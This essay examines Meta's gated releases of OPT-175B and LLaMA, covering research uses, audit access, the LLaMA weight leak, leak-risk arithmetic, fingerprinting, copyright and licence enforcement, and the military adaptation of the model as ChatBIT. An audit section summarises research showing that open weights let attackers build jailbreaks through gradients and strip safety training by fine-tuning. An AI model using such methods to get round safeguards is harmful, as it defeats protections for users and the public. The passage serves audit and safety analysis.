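| Study | Models used | Did it need OPT-175B? | Would BLOOM-176B have served? |
|---|---|---|---|
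| Bansal and colleagues | OPT-66B | No | Not needed |
| GPTQ | OPT and BLOOM, all sizes | For one of its two largest tests | Yes, and the team used it too |
| SparseGPT | OPT, all sizes, and BLOOM-176B | For one of its two largest tests | Yes, and the team used it too |
| FlexGen | OPT-6.7B, 30B and 175B | Only for the accuracy check | Probably |
| HELM | 30 models, including OPT-66B, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B | Yes, because it was testing OPT-175B | No |

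None of the four methods studies needed a request-gated model. Frantar and colleagues compressed both OPT-175B and BLOOM and got similar results. Sheng and colleagues expected FlexGen's approach to work on BLOOM because its structure is similar. HELM did need OPT-175B, but only because it was one of the models being tested.

OPT was better than BLOOM for studying how results change with size, because it had versions at 13, 30, 66 and 175 billion weights, while BLOOM jumped from 7.1 billion to 176 billion. When GPTQ compressed OPT models to 3 bits per weight, perplexity (lower is better) was 10.27 for the 30-billion model, 14.16 for the 66-billion model and 8.68 for the 175-billion model. With only the ungated OPT models, Frantar and colleagues would have seen compression work better as size increased, then much worse at 66 billion. The OPT-175B result showed that OPT-66B was an exception.

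OPT-175B was also better than the multilingual BLOOM for some English-language research. It predicted the last word of an English passage correctly 75.6% of the time, against 67.4% for BLOOM. As a replica of GPT-3, it was the natural substitute for anyone who wanted to study that model.

OPT-175B also came out shortly before BLOOM, and Frantar and colleagues had both models by the time they published GPTQ in October 2022.

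These teams also seem to have differed on whether a gated model counted as open. Bansal and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles, described the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT as the largest that was openly accessible. But Frantar and colleagues called OPT-175B "openly-available", and Liang and colleagues counted it among the open models. Perhaps the request form was too small a hurdle for a well-known research group to mention.

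Five studies are too few to show what the gated release achieved. Meta had approved hundreds of organisations, and Meta AI listed uses as varied as compression, quantum physics and the analysis of clinical records. Still, the studies that used OPT's internals mostly reduced the computing needed to run models or explained how models learn from examples. Meta had justified the release as a way to study harm, but HELM, the study here that measured harm most broadly, needed only the model's output.

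### How much access does an audit need?

Casper and colleagues argued that seeing only a system's outputs is not enough for audits, by which they meant structured tests to find an AI system's risks. In their terms, black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access gives full access to weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. A third kind, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built the system, such as its code, data and internal test results.

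Their central argument concerns what a test can rule out. A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs. An auditor who tries a million prompts and finds nothing wrong has learned about those million prompts, and the one that causes trouble may be strange enough that no person would think of it. An auditor with the weights has better ways to search:

- Gradients show which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, so a program can construct attacks step by step. The results often look like gibberish, which human testers would be unlikely to type.
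- Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cited several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.
- Activations can show what information the model is using. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Reading many answers can only fail to find the problem. If a classifier trained on the activations can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that's stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on it.

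There is concrete evidence for the first two. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 at the time by building them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones. The third is more of a hope. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for interpreting activations were imperfect and that nobody had yet managed to analyse a large model thoroughly. Bansal and colleagues' study was also limited. It found which attention heads OPT-66B could do without, which is far from showing that the model would never do something harmful.

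*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it lets auditors test the actual system, works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of giving auditors more access. It leaves open when auditors need stronger access. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since the minimum may still be too little for a rigorous audit.

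Black-box test results do not seem guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, although defenders of black-box testing also claim that they are. As Casper and colleagues pointed out, a developer that knows the test questions can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault.

Auditors have reason to study what fine-tuning would reveal about a closed model, even if most people will only ever use it through its API and nobody outside the company can fine-tune it. One reason is that weights can leak, and Casper and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion as an example. To learn what would happen after a leak, an auditor has to test the model as someone with the file could use it. This seems to me the strongest reason for white-box tests of a model whose developer plans to give the weights to hundreds of organisations, and the tests would need to happen before the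 release.

Casper and colleagues, however, wanted developers to keep the weights on their own servers, and argued that auditors could do nearly all of this work without copies of the files. An auditor could run tests remotely through a specially designed API, or work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and professional rules, like those that bind financial auditors, would add a legal deterrent. With these measures, they thought, auditors might pose no greater risk of a leak than the developer's own staff.

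By that standard, the OPT release shared a lot of information but had weak security. The public code and logbook count as outside-the-box access, and approved applicants had full white-box access. Of the safeguards Casper and colleagues later proposed, Meta used only the legal kind, and its licence was loose.

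## How did LLaMA's weights leak within a week, and could Meta have prevented it?

### Why Meta used a form again

In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised it as a tool that could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Users found that it produced convincing but false science, some of it offensive, and Meta took the demo down after three days. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced false statements but reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat (2023).

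Joelle Pineau later told VentureBeat that Meta had probably misjudged what people would expect of Galactica. Her team had meant it as a research project, but people treated it as a product that would write their papers for them. Meta had also released it without a guide to responsible use. She said that if she were doing it again, Meta would "manage the release". When someone asked why researchers had to fill out a form to get LLaMA, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

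Both answers present the form mainly as protection against bad publicity. A form makes clear that the model is a research tool with known faults, and it keeps casual users from trying the model and complaining. Even a fairly careless approval process can do that. But Meta AI also said in its announcement that it was restricting LLaMA to prevent misuse. That required keeping the files away from everyone who might misuse them, which is much harder because a single public copy defeats the purpose.

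### What made LLaMA worth leaking

LLaMA came in four sizes: 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Earlier research had suggested that, for a given training budget, a model with 10 billion weights should be trained on about 200 billion tokens. *LLaMA* argues that this advice ignores the computing power needed to run the model afterwards. Training a small model for longer takes extra computing power once, but everyone who runs it later uses less. The 7-billion-weight model was still improving after a trillion tokens. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, compared with roughly 180 billion for OPT-175B.

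This is how a model with 13 billion weights could compete with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest next event (HellaSwag) | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 70.2 | 73.0 |
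| School science, harder questions (ARC) | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 57.6 | 56.4 |
| Reading exams for high-school students (RACE) | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 43.9 | 46.9 |

Meta's 13B model did beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, as the company claimed, but most of the margins are small. The team took GPT-3's scores from earlier papers instead of running the tests itself, so differences in set-up may explain some of the margins. GPT-3 also dated from 2020, and by early 2023 a newer OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, had scored 77.4 on the 57-subject exam, compared with 63.4 for LLaMA-65B.

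For hobbyists, though, the important comparison was with other models they could run at home, and LLaMA was much better than those. Anyone with the weights could also try to improve it by fine-tuning it to follow instructions, which in a brief experiment in the paper raised the 65B model's score on the 57-subject exam from 63.4 to 68.9.

### How applicants got the files

Researchers applied through a Google form, and Meta decided case by case. According to the download instructions for *LLaMA*, approved applicants received an email with a "signed" web address, which contained a code authorising the download. They pasted this address into a short script from Meta that downloaded the files.

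The weights came with a non-commercial research licence. LeCun caused confusion by posting that Meta was releasing the models to researchers under GPL v3, an open-source licence that permits commercial use. That licence covered the code for running LLaMA, not the weights. Meta's other descriptions were also unclear, as the announcement called the release public and the conclusion of *LLaMA* described the models as "released openly".

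When Meta announced LLaMA's successor on 18 July 2023, it said that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first version (Meta, 2023). That is nearly 700 a day, about 13 times the rate for OPT-175B in its first twelve weeks, though some of the applicants probably heard of LLaMA only because it had leaked. Meta didn't say how many requests it approved, so the number of people who had the files when the leak happened isn't public.

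### The leak

A user called "llamanon" posted a link to the weights on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous discussion site, in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-playing. The link was to a torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, so no central host can delete them.

Reports differ on the date of the leak. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both put it on Friday 3 March 2023. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* put it at around 9:45 p.m. in India on Thursday 2 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in the United States. Perhaps the American reporters dated the leak from when the link began to spread more widely. Thursday seems the better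 date because that report gives a time, but it rests on one report. That date puts the leak six days after the release, or seven if the other reports are right.

The link soon reached Meta's page for LLaMA on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files), someone suggested distributing the model through the torrent to save bandwidth and included Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process. Another pull request offered a torrent with an alternative set of the weights.

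Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who published his interview with The Verge online as shawwn (2023), is the only source for most of what happened next. He had no connection with the original leak. He started downloading the torrent, found it slow and looked through the files that had already arrived. One was Meta's download script, which still contained the leaker's personal link. The link still worked, and it fetched the files directly from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes per second, compared with about 11 for the torrent. Presser announced this on Twitter and published a script that used the link.

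In a log on an early version of his *llama-dl* project page, shawwn wrote at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, apparently on Sunday 5 March, that Meta had closed the link. Seventy-five minutes later, he wrote that he had copied everything to Cloudflare R2, an online storage service, and changed the script to download from there.

Hosting such a large download used to be expensive, because storage companies usually charge for every gigabyte that leaves their servers. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per gigabyte, a thousand people downloading all four models would have cost Presser about $12,000. Cloudflare's service charged nothing for outgoing data. He assumed thousands of people had used his copy, but he had no count.

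Presser's file list has all four models, totaling 235 gigabytes. Analytics India Magazine mentioned only the 7B and 65B versions, but Presser checked that his files were identical to those in the torrent, so at least the torrent he used was complete.

By Presser's account, Meta shut off the link within about two hours of his announcement. But if llamanon posted on Thursday at the time reported, the link had by then been in a public torrent for more than two and a half days, so the quick closure doesn't show that Meta was watching closely. Presser found the link just by looking at a partly finished download, and Meta's staff could have done the same as soon as the pull request appeared on the company's own project page.

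Meta neither confirmed nor denied that the files were genuine. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). By then, anyone could download the model. According to Fortune (2023), Meta also said it would not stop its open research practices. It began sending takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights.

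### Where each control failed

Presser believed the leaker was an outside applicant whom Meta had approved, not a Meta employee. This is the most likely explanation, but the link in the torrent proves only that the files came through one applicant's account. The applicant might have forwarded the email to a friend, or someone might have got into their inbox.

If the leaker was an approved applicant, it isn't clear what question on a form would have exposed them, since many genuine researchers also believe that models should be free for everyone. Interviews or reference checks would have taken far more time. Even at five minutes per application, 100,000 requests would take one full-time employee about four years.

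Meta gave applicants signed download links, and its server apparently didn't check whether the person using a link was the applicant, so a stranger like Presser could use one. Meta could have made each link expire after a day, limited the number of downloads or required people to log in. Any of these measures would probably have stopped Presser from using the link, but they wouldn't have affected the torrent, because the leaker had already downloaded the files legitimately.

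Meta presumably kept a record of which download link it had sent to whom, and Presser said he would be "shocked" if it didn't look up the link in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had put a unique code in the model to catch leakers, but this was more likely just the signed link, which Meta needed anyway to control downloads. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak had come from.

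The leaker left the link in by accident. If they had deleted the script before making the torrent, the remaining files probably wouldn't have identified the leaker. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked model with Meta's official one for The Verge and found that they matched. If Meta had slightly altered each recipient's copy, the two should have differed, unless Di Ferrante's official copy was the leaker's own.

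Deterrence also depends on whether people expect punishment. On his project page, Presser told users that Meta would damage its reputation if it went after people for using something it advertised as open source, though he added that using someone else's link might technically be illegal. Describing LLaMA as open had earned Meta goodwill, but it also made the restrictions look less serious.

Once one person shared the files, Meta had no technical means of stopping others from copying them. At the torrent's speed of about 11 megabytes per second, the 7B model would take about 20 minutes to download and the 65B model a little over three hours. People usually share a torrent's files while downloading them, so the files become easier to get as more people download them. Closing the leaker's link left all the other sources available.

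### The chance that somebody leaks

It's possible to put rough numbers on how hard this problem is. Suppose a developer gives the weights to n recipients, and each has a probability p of leaking them. The chance that one particular recipient keeps the files private is 1 − p. If the recipients act independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

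chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, the formula gives the earlier figure of 49% for OPT-175B's 668 approved entities. With a hypothetical 5,000 recipients, the chance of a leak is over 99%, because 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ is less than 0.01. Nobody knows the true value of p, so the table shows how the chance of a leak changes with it.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 100 recipients | 668 recipients | 5,000 recipients |
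|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 6% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 49% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

To keep the overall risk at 5% with 5,000 recipients, a developer would need p to be about one in 100,000. A form and a licence seem unlikely to make people that reliable, especially since p covers theft and carelessness as well as deliberate leaks.

However, the formula makes the strong assumption that every recipient is equally likely to leak the model. Most researchers probably have almost no interest in leaking it, while a few might apply for that purpose. One applicant with a 50% chance of leaking adds as much risk as 693 applicants with a 0.1% chance each. Better vetting could therefore help a lot if it caught the few people planning a leak, even if it didn't reduce the risk from anyone else.

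Recipients are also hard to count, because one approved laboratory might keep the files on a server that 30 people can use. The risks of a leak through each of them aren't independent, since they share the same security and probably have similar attitudes.

The biggest problem is the assumption that recipients act independently. They all read the same news, and excitement about a model might make all of them more likely to leak it. Suppose there is an even chance that a model attracts little interest and nobody leaks it, or that it attracts a lot of interest and each recipient has a 0.2% chance of leaking it. Each recipient's average chance of leaking the model is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak is 37% instead of 49% with 668 recipients, and about 50% instead of over 99% with 5,000.

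The simple formula overstates the risk when recipients' behaviour is linked in this way, but if interest in the model is high, the chance of a leak is still 74% with 668 recipients and almost 100% with 5,000. By late February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Meta had good reason to expect a lot of interest in a model that it said could beat GPT-3 on a single GPU.

### Why didn't OPT-175B leak?

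Vice described the LLaMA leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. If that is right, OPT-175B had gone ten months without a public leak, although Meta had approved hundreds of organisations for access.

Luck might be enough to explain why OPT-175B did not leak. If each of the 668 recipients had a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, there was a 51% chance that none of them would. If each had a 0.45% chance, there was still a 5% chance of no leak. The lack of a leak is therefore weak evidence that Meta's approval process was secure.

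The size of the download probably didn't matter much. OPT-175B's files were only about one and a half times the size of the four LLaMA models combined. At the speed of the LLaMA torrent, OPT-175B would have taken nine hours to download, which a hobbyist could do overnight.

Running the model was a much bigger obstacle. Even at 8 bits per weight, OPT-175B needed three A100s, so a leaked copy would have been useless to nearly everyone on 4chan. LLaMA-65B needed only one A100 at 8 bits, and on 5 March 2023 Presser's page quoted a user who was already running it that way on a rented GPU for $1.50 an hour. Analytics India Magazine reported that people had also got LLaMA working on an RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, and that one researcher had run the 7B version on an ordinary processor at several words per second.

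Hobbyists also had less reason to want OPT-175B, because they could download OPT-66B or, from later in 2022, BLOOM instead. LLaMA had no free equivalent. Presser told The Verge that the largest public language model before LLaMA had only 20 billion weights. He was wrong, since he had overlooked BLOOM and OPT-66B, but his mistake suggests that hobbyists had little interest in those models.

ChatGPT also changed the demand. Meta released OPT-175B about seven months before ChatGPT came out, when few people had used a capable chatbot. By March 2023 millions had, and some wanted a version they could run at home and alter. Presser expected to have a private ChatGPT on his laptop within a year or two, reading his emails and booking his doctor's appointments.

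Two models are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed. Hardware and demand seem the most important, because they determine how many people would benefit from a leak. Meta had lowered the hardware barrier itself by making LLaMA so efficient, but it relied on much the same kind of approval process it had used for OPT-175B, which few people could run.

### Would fingerprints have helped?

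A developer can make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights. A simple version would work like this:

1. Choose a million of the model's weights to mark.
2. For each recipient, draw a secret random list of a million plus and minus signs.
3. In that recipient's copy, move each marked weight up or down by a tiny amount, ε, according to the list. The changes are too small to affect the model's output noticeably.
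4. If a copy leaks, subtract the original weights from it and compare the differences with every recipient's list.

The comparison gives each recipient a score:

score = average of (leaked weight − original weight) × (sign on the recipient's list) ÷ ε

For the person whose copy leaked, the signs always match the differences, so every term equals 1 and so does the score. For everyone else, the signs match about half the time, so the terms mostly cancel out and the score is typically within a few thousandths of zero. The developer could identify one leaker among 5,000 recipients with little doubt.

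The mark would be fairly hard to remove. Quantisation changes every weight, but the rounding errors are unrelated to the secret list, so they tend to cancel out if the developer has marked enough weights. If two recipients averaged their copies to hide the source, each would score about 0.5, and the developer would identify both. Someone who knew about the scheme could add random noise to the weights, but enough noise to hide the mark would also damage the model.

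Meta would have had to prepare a separate version of the files for every recipient. Researchers also couldn't have confirmed that they had exactly the same files as their colleagues, a useful check when repeating an experiment. These drawbacks seem small compared with the cost of training the model.

But a fingerprint helps only after a leak, when the developer can use it to identify whose copy got out. By then the files are on thousands of computers. The fingerprint also can't show whether the recipient leaked the model or had a laptop stolen, so the developer would need more evidence before accusing anyone.

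Fingerprinting is mainly useful as a deterrent, and only for recipients who know about it. Suppose that warning applicants about fingerprints cuts the chance that each one leaks from 0.1% to 0.01%. With 668 recipients, the overall risk falls from 49% to 6%. With 5,000, it falls from over 99% to 39%. With 100,000, the number of requests Meta received, it stays almost 100%. Fingerprinting would have made a small gated release considerably safer, but it would not have prevented a leak from a very large one. It also would not deter someone willing to accept the consequences.

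### What else could Meta have done?

Meta could have given the weights to far fewer people. With 50 recipients, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the overall risk of a leak would have been about 5%. But this limit would have shut out most of the researchers Meta said it wanted to help, particularly those without connections at large companies.

Meta could also have kept the weights on its own servers and given researchers the kind of remote access that Casper and colleagues later proposed for auditors, but it would have had to build the system and pay for their computing.

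Meta also had commercial reasons to distribute the weights. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Facebook was using open access to distinguish itself from its competitors. Anthropic had an interest in the argument for keeping models closed, but Clark's description fits Meta's announcements reasonably well. If Meta had kept LLaMA on its own servers, the model would have looked a lot like OpenAI's products.

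If Meta wanted thousands of researchers to have their own copies, it could probably have delayed a leak but not prevented one. Even a few months' delay might have helped, because Meta could have used the time to study how approved researchers were using the model and to prepare for the weights becoming public. Nothing in its announcement suggests that it had planned for a leak.

Chris Meserole, who ran the Brookings Institution's programme on AI, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". The model was still relatively closed to the public, he said, but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it. This is slightly exaggerated, since ordinary people could use the torrent too. But a university researcher who wanted to stay within the licence still had to apply and wait for an answer, while someone planning to send spam could start the download immediately.

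Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, favoured open models and had helped to publish one, but she told The Verge that leaks like LLaMA's would reduce trust between companies and the academics they share research with. If people don't respect the conditions a company sets, she argued, companies will find it harder to release things. This would mostly hurt researchers who had kept their copies private.

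## Could licences and copyright claims hold back the copies?

After the torrent became public, Meta could still invoke the licence that approved applicants had accepted and its claim to own the copyright in the weights. A licence binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas copyright applies to everyone, including someone who found the files on 4chan. Meta's position against the general public therefore depended on whether copyright covers a file of numbers produced by a training program, which is still an open question. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper from August 2026, reports no settled precedent and describes protection as unlikely.

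### Who had agreed to the licence?

Under Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, an approved researcher could copy, distribute and adapt the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". The permission was "personal to you". Meta could revoke it, and the researcher couldn't transfer it.

Meta granted these rights "under Meta's copyright interests". A copyright licence permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid, so if Meta had no copyright in the weights, researchers may not have needed this permission.

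The licence could still work as an ordinary contract. An applicant who accepted the terms made a promise to Meta, and if the leaker was an approved applicant, they almost certainly broke it. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that a contract doesn't bind third parties who never agreed to it, and people could download the torrent without accepting Meta's terms.

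Most US courts treat visitors to a website as having agreed to its terms, even if they never signed anything, as long as the site displayed the terms prominently enough. A torrent has no page that displays terms, and even a copy of the licence among the files would be weak evidence of agreement, since nobody had to accept it to get the weights. Meta lost a similar argument in January 2024 in its lawsuit against Bright Data, a company that collected public information from Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach that information without logging in or having an account subject to Meta's terms.

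| Person | Has a contract with Meta? | If copyright covers weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved researcher who follows the terms | Yes | Has permission | Has made a promise that may still count |
| Approved applicant who leaks the files | Yes | Infringes copyright and breaks the contract | Breaks the contract |
| Someone who downloads the torrent | No | Infringes copyright, unless an exception applies | Probably free to use the model |

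Even a claim against the leaker would have been difficult. Meta gave LLaMA away, so its losses would have been hard to quantify. The leaker could also have argued that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, the contract. US contract law is mostly state law, and the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Without this rule, a company could use standard terms to control material that Congress had deliberately left free for anyone to use.

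Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, reasoning that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright. LLaMA's licence is similar, so courts that follow the decision would probably uphold Meta's ban on commercial use.

The federal appeals court in New York took a different approach in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that Genius's contract claim amounted to a copyright claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California, where Meta has its headquarters, dismissed similar claims by the social network X. Henderson and Lemley think a non-commercial licence for weights could fail under either decision.

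The licence did have some effect on people who wanted to avoid lawsuits. Ballard Spahr (2023), a US law firm, said in a legal alert that LLaMA was generally available for non-commercial purposes such as research. It said the same of Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. A company with lawyers had little to gain from testing whether Meta's terms were enforceable, especially when it could wait for a model with a clearer licence.

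### Does copyright protect weights?

US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2023, the month of the leak, the US Copyright Office published guidance on material made with AI. One example was a user asking for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the program determines the rhymes and the words in each line, so the Office wouldn't register the poem. It compared the user's request to instructions for a commissioned artist.

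Henderson and Lemley argue that the same reasoning may apply to training. Meta's staff chose the data, the model's size and the training method, but an algorithm set the billions of weights, so no person chose the value of any particular one.

Photography is probably the best comparison for a developer who wants copyright in model weights. Photographs have copyright even though the photographer doesn't choose the colour of each dot. But a photographer's choices about framing and light are visible in the picture, whereas it's hard to point to anything in a file of weights that expresses an engineer's choice. Developers can influence a model's behaviour, for example by training it on texts that reflect a particular political outlook. Henderson and Lemley accept that this gives people some control, but they consider it at least as indirect as writing a prompt.

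Another objection is that weights are functional. US copyright doesn't cover a procedure, process or method of operation, however someone writes it down, and weights are arguably a set of instructions for calculating the next token.

The strongest argument that copyright could protect model weights is their similarity to ordinary software. A compiled program is also a long string of numbers that people can't easily read, and in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a federal appeals court held that copying one can infringe copyright. People who downloaded LLaMA copied the whole file exactly. That looks more like copying a program than imitating one of its functions, which courts often allow.

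A compiled program gets its copyright protection from the human-written code that the compiler translates. Weights have no human-written original, so Henderson and Lemley think that copying them is different from copying a program. This seems the better view.

Critics of copyright in weights can also appeal to merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect a way of expressing an idea if there are very few ways to express it. They would argue that LLaMA's numbers can't be separated from what the model does. This is less convincing, because Meta could have retrained the model from a different random starting point and got different numbers with about the same performance. Merger fits short pieces of code that a device needs for compatibility, and Henderson and Lemley raise it only for the software that runs a model.

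Copyright probably does protect that software, since people wrote it. But that protection couldn't help Meta much, because the company had released LLaMA's code under an open-source licence and other programmers could write their own.

Meta would probably have struggled to claim the weights as a compilation, in the way that an editor can own the selection in an anthology. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory wasn't creative enough for copyright, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically collecting and filtering web pages is creative enough either. Even if it were, Meta would have rights in the selection of training data, not in the weights.

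AI companies also have good reason to avoid this argument. Authors and artists have sued them, claiming that models contain copies of their work. A developer that described its weights as a stored version of its training data would help the plaintiffs.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the UK High Court rejected a related claim by a photo agency. It held that the weights of Stable Diffusion weren't "infringing copies" under UK law, according to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*. The ruling helps developers defend against claims by the owners of training data, but it gives them no rights against someone who copies the weights.

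A developer may still have a stronger claim to ownership in the UK and the EU. UK law has a special form of copyright for computer-generated works, which might make the lack of a human author less important, but a developer would still have to show that it covers weights. A report has proposed abolishing this protection, but it remains in force unless Parliament acts, according to AIMultiple.

The EU has a separate right that protects databases because of the investment that went into them, even if they aren't creative. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) notes that copyright in weights is difficult to claim without a valid author, but argues that they could qualify as a database of numbers that can each be looked up independently. This seems a stretch, because a single LLaMA weight is useless without the others, unlike an entry in a telephone directory.

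Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, lists weights under trade secrets instead of copyright. Trade secret protection suits a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. Meta might have been able to pursue the leaker for revealing a secret, but the weights probably stopped being secret once thousands of people had downloaded them.

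Some lawyers trust contracts more. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting "the last real line of defence" for weights. The problem for LLaMA was that most people with a leaked copy had no contract with Meta.

### The takedown notices

Meta didn't need to settle any of this to get copies removed from websites. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US site that hosts other people's files avoids liability for their copyright infringement if it follows the takedown rules. A single claim can carry damages of up to $150,000, according to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, so hosts have a strong incentive to cooperate. GitHub doesn't investigate who owns the work and mainly checks that a takedown notice meets the minimum requirements.

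On 20 March 2023, fifteen days after Shawn Presser moved his copy of LLaMA to Cloudflare, OpSec Online sent GitHub a takedown notice on Meta's behalf. In the notice, Meta (2023) claimed to own the copyright in LLaMA and identified one project as infringing, Presser's llama-dl, which held his download script but not the weights. The complaint still covered the script because Meta objected to "facilitating the downloading" of its property as well as hosting it.

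GitHub users can make their own copy of someone else's project, called a fork. GitHub normally doesn't remove the forks when it removes the original, because they belong to other people who may have changed them. It may make an exception for a network of more than 100 projects if the complainant states that, based on a representative number of forks, all or most of them infringe as much as the original. OpSec included the sentence that GitHub's guide recommends, almost word for word. GitHub then processed the notice against all 403 projects in the network, including 402 forks that Meta hadn't listed.

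Presser could have replied with a counter-notice. Under its rules, GitHub restores the material 10 to 14 days after receiving one unless the complainant shows that it has filed a lawsuit. Meta would then have had to let the script come back or ask a court for an order, which would probably have raised the question of whether it owned LLaMA's weights.

It's unclear whether Presser sent one. Henderson and Lemley write that Meta eventually gave up on takedown requests as the model spread and people began contesting them. Their footnote cites only the GitHub notice, which doesn't mention any objections, so the claim needs better evidence. They also wrote in December 2024 that no developer had yet sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use.

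Meta also complained to Hugging Face about a Space, an app that a user runs on the site. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, posted a public warning about the complaint and asked Meta and the Space's owner to respond there. The post has no date, but it describes the complaint in nearly the same words as the GitHub notice, so the complaint and the notice were probably part of the same effort. In the only visible reply, someone points out that a link to a related discussion no longer worked.

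The notices made LLaMA somewhat harder to find. Before them, a programmer who came across llama-dl on GitHub could download the weights within hours without knowing anything about 4chan. The notices also served as a warning to people who wanted to publish derivative models on the large platforms. Some of these developers published only weight deltas, which were useless without Meta's original weights.

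The notices had almost no effect on the torrent. GitHub and Hugging Face could respond to a complaint because they controlled the pages, but no company controlled the torrent. Meta could have complained to sites that listed it, but anyone could post the link again elsewhere.

The same Act also bans people from getting around passwords and similar controls on access to copyrighted works. This might have applied to people who used the leaker's personal link to download the files from Meta's servers, but not to people who used the torrent, because they hadn't got around any control. Even against those who used the link, Meta would have had to show that LLaMA was a copyrighted work, which was already the weak point in its position.

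Meta had reasons not to sue. The leak had already happened, and a lawsuit could have made things worse. If a court had ruled that copyright doesn't cover weights, Meta would have lost the legal basis for its takedown notices as well as the case. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies are unsympathetic plaintiffs when they try to restrict copying, because they train their models on other people's web pages. Meta has also repeatedly tried to stop others from collecting data from its own sites, so a ruling that copyright law overrides its terms could have hurt its main business.

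### Could Meta enforce a ban on military use?

Restrictions on how people use a model are even harder to enforce than restrictions on copying. A copy on a public website is easy to find, but a developer can't see what someone does with the weights on a private computer.

In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, published by Reuters on 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built a chatbot called ChatBIT from a 13-billion-weight Llama model. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They had adapted the model to answer questions on military subjects and to help gather and process intelligence. In a paper published in June 2024, they said they hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang couldn't confirm ChatBIT's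 capabilities, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone was using it.

Meta's terms banned military use. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce those terms because the models were public.

Joelle Pineau played down ChatBIT because it had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that go into most models. This comparison is misleading, because Meta had already paid for that stage of the Llama model's training. The small number of records doesn't show whether ChatBIT was any good.

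It's also uncertain which model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang called it Llama 2 13B and said Meta released it in February 2023. But Meta released the original LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it simply Llama-13B.

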